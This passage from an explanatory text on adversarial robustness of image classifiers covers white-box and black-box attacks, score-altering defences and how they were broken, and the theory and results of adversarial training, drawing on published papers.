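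On ImageNet, this attack could make the network assign an image any chosen label by changing only the lowest bit of each colour value. Elsewhere, its advantage over the iterative sign method was small. With the easiest target class on CIFAR-10, the iterative sign method needed a smaller change to the image (0.0078 against 0.0092) and ran about ten times faster.

### How defensive distillation failed

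Papernot and colleagues had proposed defensive distillation to protect any standard neural network. The defender first trains a network with a modified softmax that divides every logit by a "temperature" T, such as 100. The defender then trains a second network of the same size, also at temperature T, using the first network's output probabilities as labels. Once the second network is in use, the defender sets T back to 1. Papernot and colleagues expected training on probabilities to make the network smoother and less prone to odd errors between training examples.

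The defence cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but much of this drop came from the way computers store numbers. To produce the same probabilities when its logits are divided by 100, the network has to learn logits about 100 times as large. Logits of 4, 2 and 1 for cat, dog and frog become 400, 200 and 100. At T = 1, the probability of "dog" is then about 10⁻⁸⁷, which a standard 32-bit number stores as zero. The gradient also rounds to zero, so attacks that use it have no direction in which to change the input.

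JSMA failed against defensive distillation even when it used logits. It gives a change from −100 to −90 in a very unlikely class's logit the same weight as a change of 10 in the leading class's logit, although the first has practically no effect on the output. Distillation magnified such irrelevant changes. An earlier note by Carlini and Wagner, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), made JSMA work again by dividing the logits by the temperature T again, taking gradients after the softmax and simplifying how the attack chose pixels.

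All three of Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded on 100% of images against distilled networks. Multiplying the logits by 100 doesn't move the boundary between classes. In the two-pixel example, it lowers the required c from 0.08 to 0.0008, which the search over c finds.

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation added "almost no value". That is a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where the average ℓ2 distance for random targets rose from 0.33 to 0.60, but a change of 0.60 spread evenly over the image is still less than 3 of the 255 steps per colour value. On MNIST, they varied the distillation temperature from 1 to 100 and found practically no correlation between temperature and the distance to the nearest adversarial example found.

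Carlini and Wagner also broke defensive distillation without using the distilled network's gradients. They used a large margin κ to create adversarial images against an ordinary MNIST network, then gave those images to the distilled network. At κ = 40, every image fooled the distilled network.

### FAB: following the boundary

In their experiments, Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, wanted DeepFool's simple geometry without its habit of stopping too soon. Their attack, FAB, has no c and no step size to tune. It repeats these steps:

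1. Approximate the network by a linear model at the current image and find the nearest class boundary, as DeepFool does.
2. Find the closest valid image on that boundary to the current image, and the closest one to the original.
3. Move to a weighted average of these two points, going slightly past the boundary.
4. If the label is now wrong, record the image, then move 10% of the way back to the original and continue from there.

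After the last round, FAB runs a short search along the line back to the original input to trim any excess distance. In the two-pixel example with the default settings, FAB first lands at a distance of 0.21, moves back to 0.189 and then lands at 0.201. DeepFool would also have stopped at the boundary here, but when the boundary is curved, FAB can keep following it to points closer to the original.

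FAB is also unaffected by the size of the logits. Multiplying them by 100 turns a gap of 1 into 100 and a slope of 5 into 500, and the distance is still 0.2. Croce and Hein tested this on a CIFAR-10 network from a 2020 defence, at 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD | 90.2% |
| PGD, logits divided by a million | 12.9% |
| The same with larger steps | 2.5% |
| FAB | 0.3% |

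The problem with defensive distillation recurred four years later. Much of the apparent robustness disappeared when the attacker rescaled the logits, which does not change any predicted label.

In ℓ2 tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, average robust accuracy was 35.6% under FAB, 44.9% under PGD, 45.1% under Carlini-Wagner and 56.1% under DeepFool. On a subset of ImageNet, PGD did slightly better than FAB in both the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, so FAB wasn't a replacement for PGD.

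### One run, every budget

A minimum-distance attack returns a distance for each image, and researchers can use these distances to calculate an upper limit on robust accuracy at any budget. Suppose an attack finds adversarial examples for ten correctly classified images, three at a distance of 0.01 and seven at 0.04. Robust accuracy is then at most 70% at a budget of 0.02 and zero at 0.05.

Suppose all ten images have a distance of 0.03 on a second network. At a budget of 0.02, the second network scores 100% and the first scores 70%. At 0.035, the second falls to zero while the first stays at 70%, so a test at only one budget would miss the reversal.

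The ranking of real networks also changes with the perturbation budget. In *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), Scionis, Melis and colleagues ranked 20 CIFAR-10 networks at a range of ℓ2 budgets, and 17 of them moved by at least five places. When they ranked ten ImageNet networks in the ℓ∞ norm, all ten moved by at least two places.

Computing the whole curve can also take less time with a minimum-distance attack. Croce and Hein report that, with 100 restarts on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, FAB took 12,093 seconds and PGD took 31,900 seconds for five budgets. They acknowledge that PGD could save time by skipping images it had already attacked successfully at a smaller budget.

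A fixed-budget attack can do the same job if the attacker wraps it in a search over ε, doubling the budget after a failure and halving it after a success, then narrowing the range. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, did this when they compared 20 attacks in 102 implementations. They allowed each attack 2,000 forward and backward passes per image and scored how close its perturbations came to the smallest that any attack found. A score of 100% means that it matched the best known distance on every image. These are some of the ℓ2 scores on CIFAR-10:

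| Attack | Undefended network | Adversarially trained network | Network with obscured gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score of any attack | 98.9% | 98.4% | 95.8% |
| Auto-PGD with a search over ε | 96.8% | 95.7% | 95.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 96.0% | 94.4% | 79.0% |
| FAB | 96.9% | 95.6% | 1.2% |
| DeepFool | 67.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |

The last column shows an exception to Croce and Hein's claim that FAB resists gradient masking, where a network still has adversarial examples but its gradients no longer help attacks find them. FAB can handle badly scaled logits, but it relies on the local slope to predict where the boundary is, and on this network the prediction was useless. It still changed the label of nearly every image, but with perturbations far larger than necessary.

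The implementation matters as well as the algorithm, since five libraries' versions of Carlini-Wagner scored between 65.3% and 96.0% on the undefended network. One of the weaker versions computes two gradients separately where one would do, so it reaches the limit of 2,000 passes sooner. That limit also puts Carlini-Wagner itself at a disadvantage. For their comparison of objectives, Carlini and Wagner ran 10,000 steps for each of 20 values of c, or about 400,000 passes.

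Most of the top-ranked attacks ignore the gradient's length and shorten their steps as they go. No attack that ranked first for any norm used a fixed step size, and no single attack was best on every image.

### Combining minimum-distance attacks

Different attacks work best on different images, so Scionis and colleagues combined them and kept the smallest perturbation found for each image. Their pool included a new version of Auto-PGD that shrinks its perturbation budget after each success and expands it after each failure. They built each ensemble from scratch by repeatedly giving more passes to whichever attack improved the result most per pass. They chose the ensembles using 17 networks and tested them on 13 others.

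They compared the results with AutoAttack, the fixed ensemble of four attacks that researchers normally run at one standard budget per norm. With 12,000 passes per image, the new ensembles did at least as well on this many of the 13 networks:

| Norm | Over the whole range of budgets | At AutoAttack's standard budget |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 (the sum of all changes) | 13 | 10 |
| ℓ2 | 12 | 13 |
| ℓ∞ | 10 | 5 |

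The gain was largest in the ℓ2 norm, where the ensembles lowered robust accuracy at the standard budget by 1.5 percentage points on average. For one ImageNet network, robust accuracy fell from 20.3% to 15.5%. In the ℓ∞ norm, AutoAttack was still ahead by 0.2 points on average. The comparison across the whole range of budgets is less direct, because AutoAttack tests one budget at a time, so Scionis and colleagues had to draw its curve through ten measured points.

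A developer can also save effort by rejecting a new network early if its curve after 4,000 passes lies below an older network's curve after 12,000, because further passes can only lower the new curve. That holds for this ensemble, but a stronger attack might lower the older network's curve even more.

The pool of attacks didn't include Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool or FAB. Every attack in it needs gradients, so Scionis and colleagues warn that their ensembles can't faithfully evaluate defences that obscure gradients or contain steps with no gradient.

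## How can an attack succeed without the model's gradients?

A black-box attacker can't compute the target's gradients, but can use those of a similar network instead, or query the target and use its outputs to guide the search for an adversarial input. The attacker needs far fewer queries when the outputs include a score for each class than when they contain only a label.

### Borrowing another network's gradients

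A transfer attack computes the perturbation on a substitute network and applies it to the target. Carlini and Wagner used an ordinary MNIST network as the substitute to fool a distilled one.

A linear model shows why a perturbation computed on a substitute can fool the target. In the earlier example with 3,072 weights of 0.01 or −0.01, the best perturbation at 8/255 raised the score by 0.96. Suppose a substitute's weights have the same sign as the target's in 80% of positions. The best perturbation for the substitute then raises the target's score in 80% of positions and lowers it in 20%, so the net increase is 60% of the maximum, or 0.58. That is enough to change the label of an image with a score of −0.5 from "cat" to "dog". With 60% agreement, the score rises by only 0.19 and the label stays "cat".

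Adversarial examples often transfer between networks, so an attacker can craft them using the gradients of a substitute network. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) notes that success rates can reach 100% in some settings if the attacker uses several substitutes at once. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks by Leveraging Decision Boundary Information* (2023) reports that different networks' gradients are more alike at the decision boundary, where two classes tie, so its proposed attack uses the substitute's gradients at nearby boundary points.

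Transfer gets weaker as the substitute and the target differ more, and a good substitute usually requires some of the target's training data. Papernot and colleagues avoided needing that data by training a substitute on synthetic images that the target had labelled, but as of 2017 nobody had shown that this worked on datasets much more varied than MNIST. Defenders can also train on adversarial examples made with other networks. According to Brendel and colleagues, a defence of this kind withstood nearly every attack in a 2017 competition.

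### Estimating a gradient from scores

If the target returns scores, the attacker can use them to estimate the gradient. They raise one pixel value slightly, divide the change in score by the size of the step, and repeat this for every pixel value. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so one full gradient takes 3,073 queries, including one for the unchanged image, and 40 steps of PGD would take about 123,000.

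*ZOO* (2017), short for zeroth-order optimisation, attacked networks using differences in their output scores, without a substitute model. It performed about as well as the Carlini-Wagner attack and better than substitute-based attacks, but needed more iterations than an attack with real gradients.

NES (natural evolution strategies), which Ilyas and colleagues adapted for this purpose in 2018, saves queries by changing every pixel value at once in random directions u:

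$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{J(x+\mu u_k)-J(x)}{\mu}\,u_k$$

Here J is the margin, the correct class's score minus the highest other score, and μ is a small step. In the earlier two-pixel example, the margin was 1 − 3δ₁ − 4δ₂, so its true gradient is (−3, −4). The direction (1, −0.5) gives a slope of −1 and an estimate of (−1, 0.5), which has the wrong sign for the second pixel. The direction (0.5, 1) gives a slope of −5.5 and an estimate of (−2.75, −5.5). The average of the two estimates is (−1.875, −2.5), which points in the same direction as the true gradient because the two directions sampled are perpendicular and have the same length.

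A few dozen directions are too few to recover 3,072 slopes accurately, but an attack can make progress if the estimate points roughly the right way. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) tested NES with 30 directions per step on CIFAR-10 and 60 on ImageNet, at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. The attack fooled undefended networks on more than 99% of images from each dataset. Successful attacks took an average of 347 queries for one CIFAR-10 network and 1,406 for one ImageNet network.

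### Square Attack: guess, check, keep

Random search doesn't estimate a gradient at all. It proposes a change and keeps it if the margin falls. The ℓ∞ version of the attack by Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, raising or lowering each colour in each stripe by ε at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position. At first it covers 5% of the image, about 50 by 50 pixels in a photograph of 224 by 224. It shrinks on a fixed schedule, eventually to 3 by 3.
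3. For each colour, choose +2ε or −2ε at random, add it to every pixel in the square, and cut the result back to the budget and the valid pixel range.
4. Query the network. If the margin is lower than the best so far, keep the change. Otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat lines 2 to 4 until the label is wrong or the queries run out.

With a budget of 8, a red value of 120 starts at 112 or 128. A draw of +16 moves 112 to 128. It also raises 128 to 144, but the cut returns it to 128. Every candidate therefore uses the whole budget.

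Squares suit image networks because many of these networks process an image through small windows, and a compact square fills more windows completely than scattered pixels do. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the design on ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet network, at a budget of 0.05:

| Version | Average queries |
|---|---|
| Scattered pixels, each with its own random signs | 401 |
| Scattered pixels, one sign per colour | 339 |
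| Square, each pixel with its own random signs | 153 |
| Square, one sign per colour, random start | 91 |
| Square, one sign per colour, striped start | 73 |

The final version always succeeded on this network within 10,000 queries. On another network, VGG-16, the median was a single query, so the stripes alone fooled the network on at least half of the images.

Square Attack is still a standard choice. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) used it for all their tests in *Dashed Line Defense* because a 2025 benchmark had found it the strongest attack of its kind. They allowed 2,500 queries per image and started from images that each network classified correctly. Accuracy fell to 1.6% on a WideResNet but only to 15.1% on MaxViT-T, the most robust of the three undefended networks they tried.

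### When the target returns only a label

Brendel and colleagues' Boundary Attack starts with a large perturbation and shrinks it. It begins from an image the network already misclassifies, such as random noise. In each round, the attack takes a random sideways step that keeps the distance to the original image the same. If the label is still wrong, it takes a small step towards the original. It rejects any move that makes the label correct.

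The attack also adjusts its step sizes. If the boundary is nearly flat over the length of a sideways step, about half of these steps should leave the input misclassified. If far fewer do, the steps are too long.

On ResNet-50, the Boundary Attack took about 1.2 million queries per image to converge, whereas Carlini-Wagner took 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes. The Boundary Attack's typical perturbation was about a third shorter than Carlini-Wagner's at its default settings. An attacker who only wanted a change too small to see needed far fewer queries. Brendel and colleagues also fooled two commercial image recognisers from Clarifai, though usually with larger perturbations than on ImageNet networks.

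The Boundary Attack learns little from the moves it rejects. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, used both outcomes to estimate the direction of the boundary. Their attack repeats three steps:

1. Search the line between the current mislabelled image and the original for the boundary, halving the interval each time. Ten queries locate it to within a thousandth of the line's length.
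2. Query images at small random offsets from that point. Count each offset as +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is correct, then average the offsets with these signs.
3. Step in the resulting direction, halving the step until the label is wrong.

In the two-pixel example, suppose the attack probes right, up, left and down from the boundary point (0.12, 0.16). The first two probes give a wrong label and the last two give the correct one, so the average is (0.5, 0.5), which is 8 degrees from the true direction, (0.6, 0.8). Far from the boundary, all four probes would give the same label and the average would be zero.

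These are median ℓ2 distances on ImageNet from the 2019 tests:

| Queries | Boundary Attack | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump, chosen wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36.86 | 9.75 | 71.99 |
| 5,000 | 31.95 | 2.30 | 38.79 |
| 20,000 | 2.71 | 0.84 | 10.95 |

A distance of 9.75 spread evenly over a photograph changes each colour value by about 6 of its 255 steps, and a distance of 0.84 changes it by about half a step. On CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump brought about 70% of its adversarial examples within 8/255 of the original images after 1,000 queries. The Boundary Attack needed 20,000 queries to do the same.

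Using fewer queries matters when attacking real services. Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute at the time, so 1,000 queries would have taken about half a minute and 1.2 million about 11 hours. Chen and colleagues point out that a provider could also treat a burst of similar queries as fraud.

### Why use them when gradients are available?

Attacks that don't use the model's gradients can still work when gradient masking defeats FGSM or PGD. FGSM failed completely against defensive distillation, but the Boundary Attack succeeded with typical perturbations only about 8% larger than on an ordinary network for MNIST and about 50% larger for CIFAR-10. Distillation inflates the network's logits, but this doesn't affect the Boundary Attack because it uses only the predicted labels. The Boundary Attack also succeeded where ℓ2 PGD failed on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues.

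Square Attack gave similar results on the MNIST network trained with logit squeezing. PGD had needed 10,000 restarts to reduce the network's accuracy to 5.0%, while a single run of Square Attack, with up to 20,000 queries, reduced it to 2.6%.

Gradient masking can still hinder an attack that uses only scores. Bandits, a successor to NES that also estimates gradients from scores, left the same network with 37.3% accuracy. Small score differences reflect the same misleading slope that PGD computes. Square Attack compares images that differ across a whole patch, so small bumps in the loss probably affect it less.

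On an adversarially trained MNIST network at ε = 0.3, the best white-box result was 88.13% robust accuracy. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reached 88.25% with 50 restarts. Similar results from such different searches are better evidence of robustness than either result alone, but both searches could still miss the same adversarial examples.

### Defences that disturb the scores

A provider can try to stop score-based attacks by returning the usual label with altered scores. Adversarial Attack on Attackers (AAA), a defence from 2022, alters the scores so that an attacker's progress looks like failure. Its simplest version divides the range of margins into intervals, of length 6 by default, and reverses the order within each one. It reports a true margin of 5 as 1 and a true margin of 4 as 2. An attacker can defeat this version by looking for higher margins instead of lower ones.

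In a second version, AAA-sine, the reported margin alternately rises and falls as the true margin increases. In 2026, Fu et al. and Dashtbani et al. both broke it by reversing the direction of the search whenever it got stuck. Dashtbani et al. call this the Pendulum attack. Its successful runs averaged 2,946 queries, compared with 115 for plain Square Attack, which succeeded far less often.

Dashtbani and colleagues proposed multiplying all the logits by a new random factor for each query. For the cat with logits 4, 2 and 1, a factor of 0.5 gives "cat" a probability of 63% and a factor of 3 gives it 99.7%. An attacker who sends the same picture twice could conclude that it had become much harder or easier to misclassify. Averaging many replies removes much of this noise, and averaging 100 replies per image roughly doubled the attack's success rate.

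An attacker may not need to average. In this example, the gap between the first and second logits is two-thirds of the gap between the first and third, whatever the random factor is. An attacker who tried to lower that ratio instead of the margin could, in principle, ignore the factor.

Fu and colleagues' own proposal, Dashed Line Defense, divides each interval into narrow bands that alternate between two rules. At their settings, it returns 0.6 for a true margin of 4 and 3.9 for a true margin of 3, so an attacker who has seen 0.6 will reject the better image. But within this interval, one rule returns only values up to 1.8 and the other only values from 1.8 upwards, so anyone who knows the settings can work out the true margin from a single reply. None of the four search tactics in their tests did this.

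*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest of these defences, which uses the network's own gradients to choose scores that point the attacker in a poor direction. The defence adds about 15% to the running time and, on ImageNet, changes the reported probabilities about twice as much as AAA does.

The table gives the share of images on which Square Attack succeeded. The query limits ranged from 1,000 to 10,000, so the rows aren't directly comparable.

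| Defence and dataset | No defence | Defence, plain attack | Defence, adapted attack | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA-sine, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 45.8% | 81.4% | Reverse when stuck |
| Random scaling, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 36–40% | 72–74% | Average 100 replies |
| Dashed Line, ImageNet | 98.4% | 27.7% | 39.1% | Sometimes accept a worse image |
| Gradient confusion, ImageNet | 97.9% | 33.8% | 30.1% | Reverse when stuck |

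The last two rows are weak evidence for the defences. The adapted attack succeeded on 39.1% of images against Dashed Line Defense, but on only 41.9% with no defence, so the low success rate mostly reflects a poor attack. Against gradient confusion, the adapted attack did worse than the plain one. Javeri and colleagues also tried averaging ten replies, which succeeded on 24.0% of images, but their defence always returns the same reply to the same image, so averaging only wastes queries.

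None of these defences hinders a label-only attack, as both Dashtbani and colleagues and Fu and colleagues acknowledge for their own methods. HopSkipJump receives the same labels whether or not the scores are altered, so an attacker who can make the extra queries can ignore the scores.

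## What does adversarial training do, and why does it blunt these attacks?

Altering a network's scores leaves its adversarial examples in place. Adversarial training changes the weights instead, with the aim of leaving no adversarial examples within the budget. Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training images low. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss an attacker can cause within the budget:

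$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

Here 𝔼 is the average over images and their labels. The inner maximisation is the fixed-budget attack on a single image, and the outer minimisation is training. Statisticians have studied min-max problems like this since Abraham Wald's work in the 1930s and 1940s.

### One training step

For CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, a training step runs as follows:

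1. Take a batch of training images with their correct labels.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD on each image from a random start, with seven steps of 2/255.
3. Compute the loss on the perturbed images, using the original labels.
4. Hold the perturbed images fixed, compute the gradient with respect to the weights, and change the weights slightly so that this loss falls.
5. Discard the perturbed images and take the next batch.

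In the earlier example, an attack raised the loss on a cat picture from 0.17 to 1.06. Adversarial training adjusts the weights to reduce the 1.06, whereas ordinary training would reduce the 0.17. The attack has to run again each time an image comes up in training, because its perturbations suit only the current weights. Mądry and colleagues used one random start each time, since the image would get a new one the next time.

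Training on images with random noise protects a network much less than training on adversarial examples, because most random perturbations barely change the loss and the network learns little from them. Goodfellow and colleagues trained MNIST networks on images with noise of up to 0.25 per pixel. FGSM with the same per-pixel limit still caused errors on 86% to 90% of images, about as many as for a network trained without noise. Training on FGSM examples reduced the error rate to 17.9%, although such networks can still fail against stronger attacks.

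### Danskin's theorem

The weight update treats the perturbation as fixed, but an attacker can choose a new one once the weights have changed. It isn't obvious that the update lowers the worst-case loss. Take a model with one weight θ and one input value, whose loss is

$$L(\theta,\delta) = \theta\delta - \tfrac{1}{2}\delta^2$$

At θ = 1 the worst perturbation is δ = 1, with a loss of 0.5. Lowering the weight θ to 0.9 reduces the loss at δ = 1 to 0.4. The attacker's best choice is now δ = 0.9, which gives a loss of 0.405, so adjusting the perturbation raises the loss by only 0.005. With a weight change a tenth as large, adjusting the perturbation would raise the loss by a hundredth as much.

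Danskin's theorem, from a 1967 book on allocating weapons, makes this general. If a single perturbation δ* gives the highest loss, then

$$\nabla_\theta \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta^*, y)$$

A training program can therefore find δ*, treat it as a constant and use the ordinary gradient. The theorem requires the loss's gradient with respect to the weights to change continuously, and the formula also requires δ* to be the true maximum and the only one. Neural networks can violate all of these conditions.

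Many networks contain components with kinks, such as the ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Mądry and colleagues consider this harmless because training should almost never land exactly on a kink.

A more serious problem is that PGD finds local peaks of the loss. Mądry and colleagues reply that each peak is the highest point in some smaller region, so the weight update still makes progress there. But the update may not lower a higher peak elsewhere. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that a poor solution to the inner problem can make the weight update misleading, and that people usually stop the inner search early.

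Even with a perfect attack, a training step can raise the worst-case loss if several perturbations tie for the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues had inferred from Danskin's theorem that the gradient at any one of the tied perturbations gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gave a counterexample. To see how the inference can fail, suppose a model has two weights, and two perturbations tie for the highest loss, with gradients (2, 1) and (−1, 1) with respect to the weights. An update based on the first gradient might change the weights by (−0.2, −0.1). The first loss falls by 0.5, but the second rises by 0.1, so the worst-case loss rises. A smaller step in the same direction would still raise it, but by less. Changing the weights by (0, −0.1) would have lowered both losses by 0.1.

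Exact ties may be rare, but near-ties can have the same effect because training takes steps of finite size. Near-ties are probably common, since Mądry and colleagues' restarts reached peaks of similar height.

Latorre and colleagues built a training method that looks for a direction suited to several perturbations at once. On CIFAR-10, it made networks robust faster early in training. But PGD training performed better on networks that combine ReLUs with batch normalisation, a common component that rescales values between layers, and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory can't explain why. The case for PGD training therefore rests mostly on experiments, such as those in which Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on perturbed images fall steadily throughout training.

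### Logistic regression, where the method is exact

For logistic regression, the inner maximisation has an exact solution. Let y be +1 for "dog" and −1 for "cat", and let the margin be m = y(w·x + b), which is positive when the label is right. The loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ). An ℓ∞ attacker can lower the margin by ε‖w‖₁ and no more, so the highest loss within the budget is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L = \ln\!\big(1+e^{-(m-\varepsilon\|w\|_1)}\big)$$

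This ignores the limits on pixel values, and those limits can only weaken the attacker. Goodfellow and colleagues derived the formula, but their printed version multiplies ε‖w‖₁ by y, which is correct only for the class labelled +1.

In the earlier example with 3,072 weights and a budget of 8/255, ε‖w‖₁ is 0.96. The worst attack raises the loss on a picture with a margin of 0.5 from 0.47 to 0.95. No attack within this budget can make the model misclassify a picture with a margin above 0.96. Training on the formula covers all allowed perturbations without running an attack.

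The formula also shows which weights adversarial training keeps. Making a weight larger helps only if it adds more to the margins than to ε‖w‖₁. Roughly, a pixel gets a nonzero weight only if its average brightness differs between dogs and cats by more than 2ε, because an attacker can shift it by ε in one direction for dogs and by ε in the other for cats. These averages count images with a high loss more heavily. When ε is 8/255, the difference must be more than 16 of the 255 brightness steps. Ordinary training has no such threshold and can use much smaller differences.

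A standard L1 penalty on large weights adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss however well the model classifies. Adversarial training instead subtracts a multiple of ‖w‖₁ from the margin inside the loss, so its effect fades as the margin grows. For a picture with a margin of 6, the worst attack raises the loss only from 0.0025 to 0.0065. Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network successfully with ε = 0.25, whereas a weight penalty with a coefficient of only 0.0025 on its first layer left it with over 5% error on the training set.

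### What a deep network loses

A deep network has no such formula for the worst case. PGD finds one perturbation, and the loss there is a lower bound on the true maximum. Training reduces this lower bound. In the earlier one-dimensional example, a search starting from zero found the peak at δ = 0.4 but missed a higher one at δ = −0.7. Training with that search would lower the peak at 0.4 but not necessarily the one at −0.7.

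Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a large enough deep network can approximate practically any function. This includes functions that give the same output everywhere around one training image and a different output around another, which a linear model can't do. But training won't necessarily find such a function.

### Why training on one attack weakens the others

FGSM, PGD, Square Attack and transfer attacks search in different ways, but at a given budget they search the same set of images. Each succeeds only if it finds an image where a wrong class has the highest logit. A loss below 0.69 guarantees a correct label, so if the loss is below 0.69 everywhere in the set, no such image exists and every attack fails. Minimum-distance attacks such as Carlini-Wagner can't find an adversarial example within that budget either.

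The defender therefore doesn't have to train on every attack. One attack is enough if it reliably finds the highest peaks in the loss, because lowering those peaks also limits how much any other attack can raise the loss.

Mądry and colleagues argued that PGD is a "universal" first-order adversary because the 100,000 restarts described earlier ended at peaks of similar height. They used five images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. The pattern held for both ordinary and adversarially trained networks, but the peaks were much lower on the adversarially trained ones. Between two peaks, the loss dipped but stayed well above its value at a random point.

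If Mądry and colleagues' conjecture is right, a network that resists PGD should resist every attack that relies on gradients of the loss. Ten images are a small sample, and they acknowledge that the restarts could have missed isolated peaks with much higher losses.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues provide a more direct test of whether robustness carries over from one attack to another. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018), they took an ordinary CIFAR-10 network and trained it for 20 more passes through the data, using only examples made by DeepFool. They then attacked it at 4/255:

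| Attack | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| DeepFool | 11.0% | 57.5% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 0.5% | 57.2% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 0.2% | 56.9% |

The network had never trained on PGD examples, yet it resisted PGD almost as well as DeepFool.

### Mądry and colleagues' results

The wide CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues gave these results at 8/255:

| Attack | Ordinary training | PGD training |
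|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 32.7% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 4.1% | 50.0% |
| PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss, 30 steps | not reported | 46.8% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 3.5% | 45.8% |

PGD found about as many adversarial examples with the Carlini-Wagner loss as with cross-entropy. Later attacks lowered the accuracy of such networks further.

On MNIST, the adversarially trained network was 98.8% accurate on clean images. Under attacks with ε = 0.3, its accuracy was 95.6% for FGSM, 94.0% for PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss, and 89.3% for the strongest attack tested, PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts. At the same ε, FGSM cut an ordinary network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%.

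Part of the MNIST network's robustness came from its first layer, which used only 3 of its 32 filters, each of which set pixel values below a threshold to zero. If the threshold is 0.4, for example, raising a black pixel from 0 to 0.3 has no effect. Mądry and colleagues tried building such features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, and PGD fooled the resulting network on every test image. Thresholds also create regions with no gradient, which probably explains why ℓ2 PGD failed on the adversarially trained network while a gradient-free attack succeeded.

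The CIFAR-10 network left more room for improvement. The inner search worked well enough during training, but much of the robustness didn't carry over to new images. Training almost solved the min-max problem on the training images, where the average loss after perturbation was 0.0218, or a probability of about 98% for the correct class. On test images, the same seven-step attack succeeded half the time.

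### Transfer attacks

Adversarial training protects even better against examples made on other networks. Mądry and colleagues ran seven-step PGD on a narrower network and gave the results to two wide networks:

| Source of the perturbed images | Ordinary wide network | PGD-trained wide network |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 95.2% | 87.3% |
| Ordinary narrow network | 10.9% | 86.4% |
| PGD-trained narrow network | 79.1% | 72.1% |

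Adversarial examples made on one ordinary network sharply reduced the accuracy of the other ordinary network but lowered the adversarially trained network's accuracy by less than a percentage point. Examples made on a second wide network with the same adversarial training were the most effective transferred attack, reducing accuracy to 64.2%. A direct attack reduced it further, to 50.0%.

In the linear example, a transfer attack worked when most of the two models' corresponding weights had the same sign. Adversarial training seems to reduce this similarity. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues found that the gradients of two ordinary networks pointed in somewhat similar directions, while those of two networks trained on FGSM examples were much less alike.

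### Why robust networks need to be larger

A boundary that separates a set of points can be simple, even a straight line. A robust boundary has to separate the boxes of allowed perturbations around those points, so it may need to bend much more. Small MNIST networks that learned the task well in ordinary training gave every image the same label when trained with PGD.

On CIFAR-10, making the layers ten times as wide raised the PGD-trained network's clean accuracy from 79.4% to 87.3%, but raised its accuracy under 20-step PGD only from 43.7% to 45.8%. The loss on perturbed training images fell from 1.11 to 0.0218, so the extra capacity helped the network far more on the training images than on new ones.

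### A smoother loss surface

Adversarial training also changes the shape of the loss around each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the loss's curvature, or how quickly its gradient changes with the input, and found that it fell sharply after training on DeepFool examples.

Curvature in the loss can bring the boundary closer to the image. Suppose the loss has to rise by 1 before the label changes, and its slope at the image is 1. Without curvature, the attacker has to move the image a distance of 1. With a curvature of 4, the loss rises by r + 2r² over a distance r, so a distance of 0.5 is enough.

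A more linear loss helps even though Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed adversarial examples on networks being too linear, because a linear loss makes a network easy to attack only when it is steep. In the example without curvature, halving the slope would double the distance to the boundary.

A smoother surface also explains why FGSM does almost as well as 20-step PGD in the DeepFool experiment. When the gradient barely changes within the budget, one step finds nearly the worst point. Adversarial training thus brings the network closer to the linear case, where FGSM solves the inner problem exactly. In this respect, it does the opposite of gradient masking, because it makes simple attacks better approximate the worst case.

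To test whether smoothness causes robustness, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained networks with a penalty on curvature instead of training them on adversarial examples. Under 20-step PGD at 8/255, a standard network trained this way was 36.3% accurate and a wide one 41.4%. Adversarial training reached 43.7% and 45.8%, and ordinary training 0%. They call their results "on par" with adversarial training, which is generous for the standard network, but the penalty alone produced most of the gain in robustness.

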